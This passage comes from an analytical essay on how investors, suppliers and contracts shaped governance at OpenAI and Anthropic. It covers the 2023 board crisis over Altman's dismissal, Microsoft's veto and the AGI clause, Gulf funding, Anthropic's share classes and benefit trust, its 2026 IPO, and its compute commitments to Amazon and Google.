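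On Thursday 16 November the four directors who wanted Altman out (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. At noon on Friday they dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal from Murati, who phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and resigned within hours, and several researchers also resigned. Scott told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had declared their loyalty to Altman and Brockman and were threatening to leave.

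Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking in the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested shares. OpenAI's directors, also looking for a solution, discussed a merger with its rival Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, testified that practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly.

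On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Altman had already decided to accept, as he wrote in a message that Microsoft (2023) published two days later.

Almost the entire staff then signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman. *OpenAI 2024-2025* reports that 745 of 770 employees (97%) signed and that Nadella offered to hire all of them. Sutskever also signed a letter backing Altman. On Monday 20 November, Nadella said publicly that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

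On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible new directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. GeekWire obtained a version of the messages with most of the names restored. Nadella and Scott rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too "mercurial". Altman said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

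Late that night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a board of Summers, D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, noted that Altman still faced an internal investigation into his conduct. He did not regain his board seat until 2024.

Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over the non-profit's board, even though Microsoft had no formal role in governing it. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. Summers's appointment suggests that Microsoft couldn't block everyone it disliked, but neither of the two candidates Nadella opposed over their ties to a competitor joined the board. Asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors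 mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

### Why the board gave way

There is a case that Microsoft had leverage over the board. If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had the researchers, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, while the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Because Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, it had little need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, and none of the released messages that GeekWire describes contains such a threat.

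Microsoft's offer also undermined the directors' last argument for holding out. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. This view is defensible if the alternative is a company that builds dangerous AI under a leader its board can't trust, but it depends on the staff scattering. If they all moved to Microsoft, they would go on building the same systems without a non-profit board to oversee them.

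But Microsoft acted partly out of weakness. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been losing them to competitors. According to Courthouse News, he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI. The board could dismiss Altman without Nadella's consent, so hiring the team was the only way he could protect Microsoft's investment.

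There is a strong case that the employees were the deciding cause, because their revolt began on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them anything. They also had a lot of money at stake. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate works out at more than $30 million for each of the 770 employees, and those who hoped to sell their shares could expect little for them if the company fell apart. Microsoft reduced that risk by promising to match their losses.

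Some people signed for reasons other than money. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. Murati had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, but she backed Altman's return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides and denied worrying about his own shares. Microsoft's offer therefore pushed people towards Altman whether or not they were willing to work at Microsoft, since it made leaving safe for those who were and gave the others a reason to want him back.

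The board made both problems worse. It gave no specific reason for the dismissal to the staff or to Microsoft, its main supplier. Nadella said he never got one and called the board's conduct "amateur city". Sutskever had based much of his memo on what Murati told him and had not checked it with the other people involved. He later testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. In three days the board appointed two interim chief executives, and the first wanted Altman back.

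The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to make their discussions disappear if he heard of them. That explains why they gave no warning, but not why they still explained so little over the weekend, when employees were deciding whom to believe. If the board had published its evidence and secured Murati's support, it might have kept a good part of the staff.

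The threatened walkout was probably decisive, because no company can function after losing 97% of its employees. The board's silence helps explain why so many joined, and Microsoft's offer made the threat credible and left the directors with nothing to gain by resisting. Without Microsoft, the employees might still have won, perhaps by threatening to follow Altman to a start-up. But a start-up would have needed months to get enough computing power to continue their work, and Microsoft already had it.

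### More suppliers and a weaker clause

Microsoft took a non-voting role on the new board, then gave it up in July 2024 amid pressure from competition regulators (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*). Its veto over major decisions turned out to give it more influence than the board role had. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon the capped-profit structure, which was making it harder to attract capital. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but that the restructuring required Microsoft's approval.

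This was close to a textbook hold-up. OpenAI had given Microsoft the veto in 2019 in return for $1 billion, and six years later it needed Microsoft's consent before a deadline. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published in October, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's models through 2032. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft agreed to the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new cloud work before anyone else could.

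Six days later, OpenAI used this freedom to sign a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to the cloud contract over eight years, according to Index.vn. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which tracks Microsoft's products and contracts, says the company "made some noises" about disputing the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft had also been reducing its dependence on OpenAI, partly by investing in Anthropic. In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their contract again (Microsoft, 2026).

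| Term | 2019 to 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, for technology short of AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with access to models through 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Who determines that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | No longer affects payments |
| Cloud supply | Microsoft exclusively, later with first refusal | Any provider, though some products stay on Azure | Any provider, with products launching first on Azure |
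| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. Losing Azure would still hurt, but OpenAI has another large provider through which it can sell its products. The gain for safety oversight is much less clear. The AGI clause was the only contract term that let the non-profit withhold its most advanced technology from its main investor, and the October 2025 agreement removed most of that power. Microsoft's rights now extend to models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the published summary doesn't define. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the April amendment ended the clause. Since the board never used the clause and had reportedly accepted a profit-based definition of AGI, OpenAI may have lost little protection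 in practice.

The October agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. It limits the computing power Microsoft can use if it builds on OpenAI's technology, but the limit is well above the size of the systems used to train 2025's leading models. The agreement therefore made OpenAI more independent but also freed Microsoft to compete with it.

*Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, although it owns only a minority of the shares. Its directors include Altman and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor whose research covers AI safety. The foundation began with few resources for checking what management told it. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026.

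Many of the employees most concerned about safety left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on how to control highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Campbell testified that OpenAI eliminated both of its long-term safety teams and that about half of her own team left rather than take other jobs at the company. Nothing in the trial record suggests that Microsoft asked for any of this. OpenAI's own leaders made the cuts while they were gaining more freedom from Microsoft.

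That freedom came with new commitments to Microsoft and Amazon totaling $388 billion, about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion. The payments are spread over many years, and revenue grew tenfold from 2023 to 2025, so OpenAI may well be able to afford them. But a board that wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons would now have to consider whether the company could still pay its suppliers.

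## Anthropic's investors: FTX, Gulf states and public shareholders

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but its contractual veto over restructuring proved very valuable. Anthropic, whose seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, has also needed enormous amounts of money from investors. It has tried to raise it without giving them much say, first by selling some of them shares without votes and later by limiting investors' say in its charter. Investors without votes can still have influence, because a company that expects to need more money has a reason to keep them happy.

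### FTX's 8%

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought about 8% of Anthropic in 2021 for $500 million, most of the $580 million funding round that Anthropic announced in April 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to AI safety causes and must have looked like a sympathetic backer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares.

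FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The collapse did Anthropic little harm, because Anthropic had already received FTX's money and a new owner of the shares would get no votes. But FTX's bankruptcy managers had to raise money for its creditors, so they put its 8% stake in Anthropic up for sale.

CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic's founders could object to a buyer for FTX's stake in the company, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds but not the United Arab Emirates. That month FTX agreed to sell about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. FTX sold the rest later in 2024 for about $452 million.

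Anthropic gave up very little by refusing Saudi money in 2024, because the proceeds of the sale went to FTX's creditors and other buyers were available. The sale therefore shows that Anthropic viewed the two governments differently, but not how it would respond when a Gulf state offered money to Anthropic itself.

### The memo on Gulf money

That question came up in July 2025, when Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes its central passages.

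Amodei began by estimating that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East. He wrote that access to this money would be a very large benefit to a company that wanted to stay at the frontier, and that staying there without it would be "substantially harder", though he did not call it impossible. He assumed that Anthropic should stay at the frontier, which some of its critics dispute.

He distinguished between taking Gulf money and building data centres in the Gulf. Anthropic had argued against large AI data centres there, and according to WIRED he still held that position. A government that hosts the machines used to train powerful AI could use them for military advantage or to pressure democracies, whereas a purely financial investor would get only a return on its money.

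The distinction makes sense because a host government could disrupt Anthropic's work more easily than a shareholder could. If Anthropic trained its models in the Gulf, the host government could cut the power or seize the machines, and the lost capacity might take many months to replace. A fund that has already paid for non-voting shares can only sell them to someone else. But this reasoning applies only to money that Anthropic has already received.

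Amodei conceded that the hope of further investment would give Gulf governments some "soft power", making their other requests harder to refuse. He also worried that the largest sums might go only to companies that agreed to those requests. These concerns come close to describing anticipatory restraint, and Amodei is the person most likely to exercise it. His answer was to raise as much as possible without conditions and refuse if the investors asked for anything more in return.

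He also conceded that the investment would "enrich dictators" and that keeping every bad person from benefiting was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy. He explained that Anthropic had wanted the US government to block big Gulf data centres because, without a rule for everyone, companies would compete by growing ever closer to Gulf states. That argument also counts against his own decision, since every developer that accepts Gulf money makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

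Two Gulf state funds then invested directly.

| Date | Fund | Transaction | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Mubadala (UAE) | Bought part of FTX's stake | FTX's creditors |
| September 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined Anthropic's $13 billion Series F round | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | MGX (UAE) | Helped lead the $30 billion Series G round | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Qatar Investment Authority | Joined the same round | Anthropic |

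MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI, so it would lose less than most investors if Anthropic fell behind its rivals. Anthropic's announcements name the funds but not what each one paid or asked for, so it is hard to judge whether Anthropic needed the money. Investors from outside the Gulf led the 2025 round and were the main leaders of the 2026 round, so Anthropic could probably have raised much of the total without Gulf funds.

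Before going public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. With hindsight, that weakens the case for taking Gulf money. But suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that has cash, and in July 2025 Amodei could not know how easily Anthropic would raise money in later rounds.

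### Five classes of shares

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) sets out five classes of stock that separate ownership from control.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
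| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few specified matters | No |

In the general vote, shareholders elect the other three directors and decide most other matters put to them. The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of that vote, so they win whenever most of them agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if they cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of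 the seven founders for 90 days.

The founders' control far exceeds their ownership. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, so all seven together would own roughly 9% of Anthropic at the public offering price. If votes were proportional to ownership, Amazon and Google would together have about three times as many as the founders. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and Class F lets them do that without losing control.

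Class N shares turn into Class A when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer, who then gets a vote. But Class A as a whole always holds 49.9% of the vote, however many shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic warns Class A investors in the filing that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Their job is to help ensure that the company balances profit against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust is legally a purpose trust, which means the trustees manage it to achieve an aim rather than to enrich a beneficiary. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October 2026 there were four trustees: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Ben Bernanke,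 a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

The trust gained its power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three eventually, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to rely on the directors they choose, who could overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

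By early October 2026 the trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the trust had still not replaced him. The board therefore had three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. During those months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, though its trustees could have secured it by appointing a fourth director.

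Mowshowitz also questions whether the trust is suited to its task, because he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is best known for technical work on AI safety, which gives his view some support. However, good judgement under pressure may matter more than technical knowledge.

### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have doubted the trust's independence for years. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough detail to show otherwise.

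Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think such a power is useful. Their paper on companies that let guardians of a mission override investors, described by Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, uses Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

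Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 board as another case in which guardians harmed their own cause. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, which should stop the trustees from going too far. Fried calls this power a kill switch. It would make the trust commercially workable, but a trust that must avoid angering investors gives weak protection when safety is expensive.

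The public offering changed who could use such a switch. Gioino wrote in June, before Anthropic created the founders' 50.1% voting share. If the rule survives and depends on the general vote, outside investors can no longer end the trust without the founders. The greater threat to the trust's independence would then come from inside the company.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one way this might work. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses a new person for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote.

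The founders' votes already elect three directors. If the designated director sided with those three, the four would form a majority, and the committee and the staff could together prevent the trust from removing that director. The founders could not appoint whomever they liked to the seat, but blocking a removal would be enough to keep a friendly majority in place during a dispute over a particular model.

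Anthropic defends founder control in the filing by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A company representative declined to comment on the structure to Reuters, whose report appears in Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). This defence is a fair reason to have more confidence in the founders than in outside shareholders, but it doesn't explain why the founders should be able to resist the trust, whose value depends on its ability to disagree with them.

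The staff revolt at OpenAI suggests that an employee vote would be a better defence. Anthropic's employees could object to a decision without threatening to leave, and the trustees would have warning before losing the company's workforce. But employees also own shares, and might oppose a director who threatened the value of those shares.

Outsiders can now at least read the trust agreement and the founders' agreement, which are among the prospectus's 33 exhibits, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Weeks earlier, loops had complained that the trust agreement was secret. The exhibits also include two irrevocable proxies that let Amodei cast the votes of charities that own Anthropic shares.

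### The public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold a small part of these, and Anthropic received $91.6 billion. It was the largest public offering in history. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

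Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that nearly half of the money came from purchases that Google and AMD had already committed to make under certain conditions. The two sales left Anthropic with about $117 billion after fees.

That is more than the $100 billion Amodei had hoped to find in the whole Middle East. The offering therefore probably did more to reduce Gulf governments' influence than any promise to resist it, because Anthropic can now refuse a fund's request without putting its next year of spending at risk. But it now has public shareholders, who can't force its decisions by voting but can sell their shares at any time.

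### What investors can do without votes

Anthropic's structure protects it well against normal shareholder pressure. Shareholders cannot replace the board, and a hostile buyer could own most of the shares without controlling the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue over a costly safety decision.

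Anthropic still needs money. Zinner reports that it has about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion over a year at the same rate. Anthropic could cover the first year's bills from its cash even if its revenue stopped growing. But its earlier cash and the new money come to about $248 billion, so most of the $900 billion has to come from future customers or investors. A long pause in releasing models would reduce revenue from customers and probably frighten investors.

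Contracts can give lenders power that shareholders lack. Rijo describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for its chips. The interest rate is 9% in normal conditions and 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, so Broadcom doesn't need a vote to impose a financial penalty for a broken promise. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

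A falling share price would make further fundraising harder. On their first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The next day they fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 120 million shares at $83, or about 240 million at half that price, which would shrink every existing owner's stake further. The founders would keep 50.1% of the votes in either case, but at the lower price their shares and employees' shares would be worth less.

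This pressure may work most effectively through employees. Shares are a large part of what AI companies offer staff, so a rival can make a better offer when the share price falls. Staff lose their Class E votes if they join a competitor, but those votes have no cash value, so the rule gives them little reason to stay. The share price could also influence the vote if a dispute over the designated director went to a ballot.

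Before the offering, Anthropic made some decisions that limited its sales. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and says in the filing that it chose not to develop image and video generators so it could use its computing for research and safety. The second decision is weaker evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of sales, because it also left more computing for the company's more profitable products. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a harder test, which is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

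Anthropic's prospectus may already reflect its new audience of public investors. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. The filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and lawyers write prospectuses cautiously for reasons unrelated to AI. But Anthropic also told investors that it might make decisions that hurt their returns. If it plays down how large those losses could be, investors will have more reason to feel misled when it makes such a decision.

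## Anthropic, Amazon and Google: suppliers that are also shareholders and rivals

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares generally carry no votes. They have other ways to influence it, because they also rent it computers, sell its models to their cloud customers, use those models themselves and compete with it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the two companies and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

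### Four roles at once

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in $8 billion by the end of 2025 through convertible notes, loans that can convert into shares. In April 2026 it bought another $5 billion of shares. Anthropic in turn agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) cites court documents that put Google's stake at about 14%. Google bought another $10 billion of shares in spring 2026.

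The table shows both relationships as of November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the contract minimums, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the financing.

| Role | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
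| Shareholder | 14.7%, as projected just before the public offering | 13.7%, on the same basis |
| Source of further money | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the offering |
| Customer and distributor | Uses Claude and sells it through Bedrock, its service for AI models | Uses Claude and sells it through its cloud |
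| Competitor | Develops its own AI models | Develops Gemini |

Contracts cap Amazon's ownership of Anthropic at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each company can waive its own cap, so the caps don't protect Anthropic much. A waiver may explain how Amazon's projected stake came to exceed 12%.

Amazon has more at stake as a shareholder in Anthropic than as its supplier. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon.

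Cloud providers also distribute Anthropic's models. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. A cloud provider could therefore hurt Anthropic without limiting its computing power, for example by promoting its own models to the same customers. Those customers could still buy from Anthropic directly, but some would take a while to switch and others might not switch at all.

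### What the totals count

In the weeks around the public offering, published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $269 billion to $895 billion. Most are reasonable, but they cover different things. The first filing left the overall total blank, so journalists worked out their own. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, counted only contracts with the three big cloud providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, added other cloud suppliers and then leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, included an estimate for chips arriving from 2028.

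Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports a total that Anthropic itself supplied on 2 November. Later that month, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted signed contracts at face value.

| Total | Who reports it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $269 billion | Rijo | Minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first filing |
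| $276 billion | Sean | The same minimums a week later, after Google's rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases, including the SpaceX contracts at their maximum value |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts plus $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips from 2028 to 2031 |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed compute contracts, including the most that Anthropic might spend under some of them |
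| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including those signed after 30 September 2026 |

The date Forlini gives for Anthropic signing the $417 billion of contracts, 31 December 2025, looks wrong. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments on that day, and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not started. Nearly all the growth in its commitments came in 2026.

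The $895.4 billion appears to exclude the estimate for 2028 to 2031, because Anthropic omits it from its table of obligations. Including that estimate would bring the total to just over $1 trillion.

The firmness of the commitments matters more for leverage than their size. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion as non-cancellable. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) places $213.8 billion in arrangements that a party may be able to end, or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. The minimums for Amazon and Google come to $231.3 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's own total. Both are among its most important suppliers, but most of the money will go to others.

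### Obligations in both directions

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can end either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Sean spreads the minimums evenly over time and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. Together, they equal about 40% of Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise, because Amazon and Google must deliver the capacity first.

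If Anthropic held back a new model for six months because of a failed safety test, it would lose sales and, on these averages, still owe Amazon and Google about $14 billion for the period. The reported terms do not penalise the delay itself, and Anthropic could use the idle machines for safety research. But the contracts make a long pause harder to afford, because Anthropic could not cut this cost while its revenue was falling.

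Google's promise of further money is tied more directly to sales. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, but some of it depends on revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far. Rijo found that the published contract hides the targets, so outsiders can't judge how narrowly. Delaying a release for safety reasons could therefore reduce revenue and postpone Google's money. This is the clearest contractual link between a safety decision and a supplier's funding. It has mattered less since the public offering, because even $20 billion is small compared with the cash Anthropic now holds.

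Amazon's $15 billion depends on milestones for computing capacity. According to Zinner, Anthropic must meet them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, interprets Amazon's quarterly report to mean that Amazon must meet them by delivering compute. If that interpretation is right, a late delivery to Anthropic would also delay Amazon's money. The amounts of capacity are redacted in the exhibits, so it is hard to tell how demanding the milestones are.

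Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion on older, interest-free loans. When they fall due, Amazon has the unusual option of subtracting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. This would help Amazon in any dispute, because it would not have to wait for Anthropic to pay.

Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment makes up about 19% of the $578 billion of contracted future business at Amazon's cloud division. If a public quarrel cut Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would also lose about $24 billion as a shareholder, more than Anthropic must pay it in two average years. Amazon would need a very strong reason to withhold computing power from Anthropic, and its competing models probably don't earn enough to give it one.

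A large shareholding can create a different pressure, though, because an investor that profits from a rising valuation has a reason to prefer fast growth, and so to dislike a long pause. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That gives Amazon a motive, but doesn't show that it has acted on it.

A supplier's chips can make it harder for a developer to leave than a contract does. Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) compete with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers write a model's training software in a general programming framework, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. To get good performance, they also adapt the model's design, and how they divide its work between machines, to that chip's memory and connections.

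*Where Dependence Sits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, argues that moving a model family to another chip takes significant engineering work and may reduce performance. Running a finished model on a different chip raises the same problem to a lesser degree. A developer can therefore be locked in even when its contract lets it buy from anyone.

According to the same analysis, there is less contractual dependence between Anthropic and Amazon than between OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon distributes Claude but has no rights to Anthropic's technology comparable to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's. If Amazon and Anthropic fell out, Amazon could not carry on with its own copy of the models, so Anthropic also has something to withhold.

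### What the prospectus warns of

Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers need computers for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warns that the suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements that "could inform their competitive strategies". Forlini quotes both warnings, neither of which is a record of anything Amazon or Google has done.

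The first warning is plausible because Anthropic has been short of computing capacity. It tells investors that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Gemini's lower figure could mean that Google meets its own needs first. It could also mean that Anthropic ordered too little capacity, since Anthropic tells investors that it has underestimated its needs in the past.

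As for the second warning, Amazon and Google learn Anthropic's plans early from its orders, because Anthropic obtains compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. They also know which of their cloud marketplace customers buy Claude and how much they spend, because they bill them. Amazon and Google may keep this information from the teams that build and sell their own models, but outsiders would be unable to verify that.

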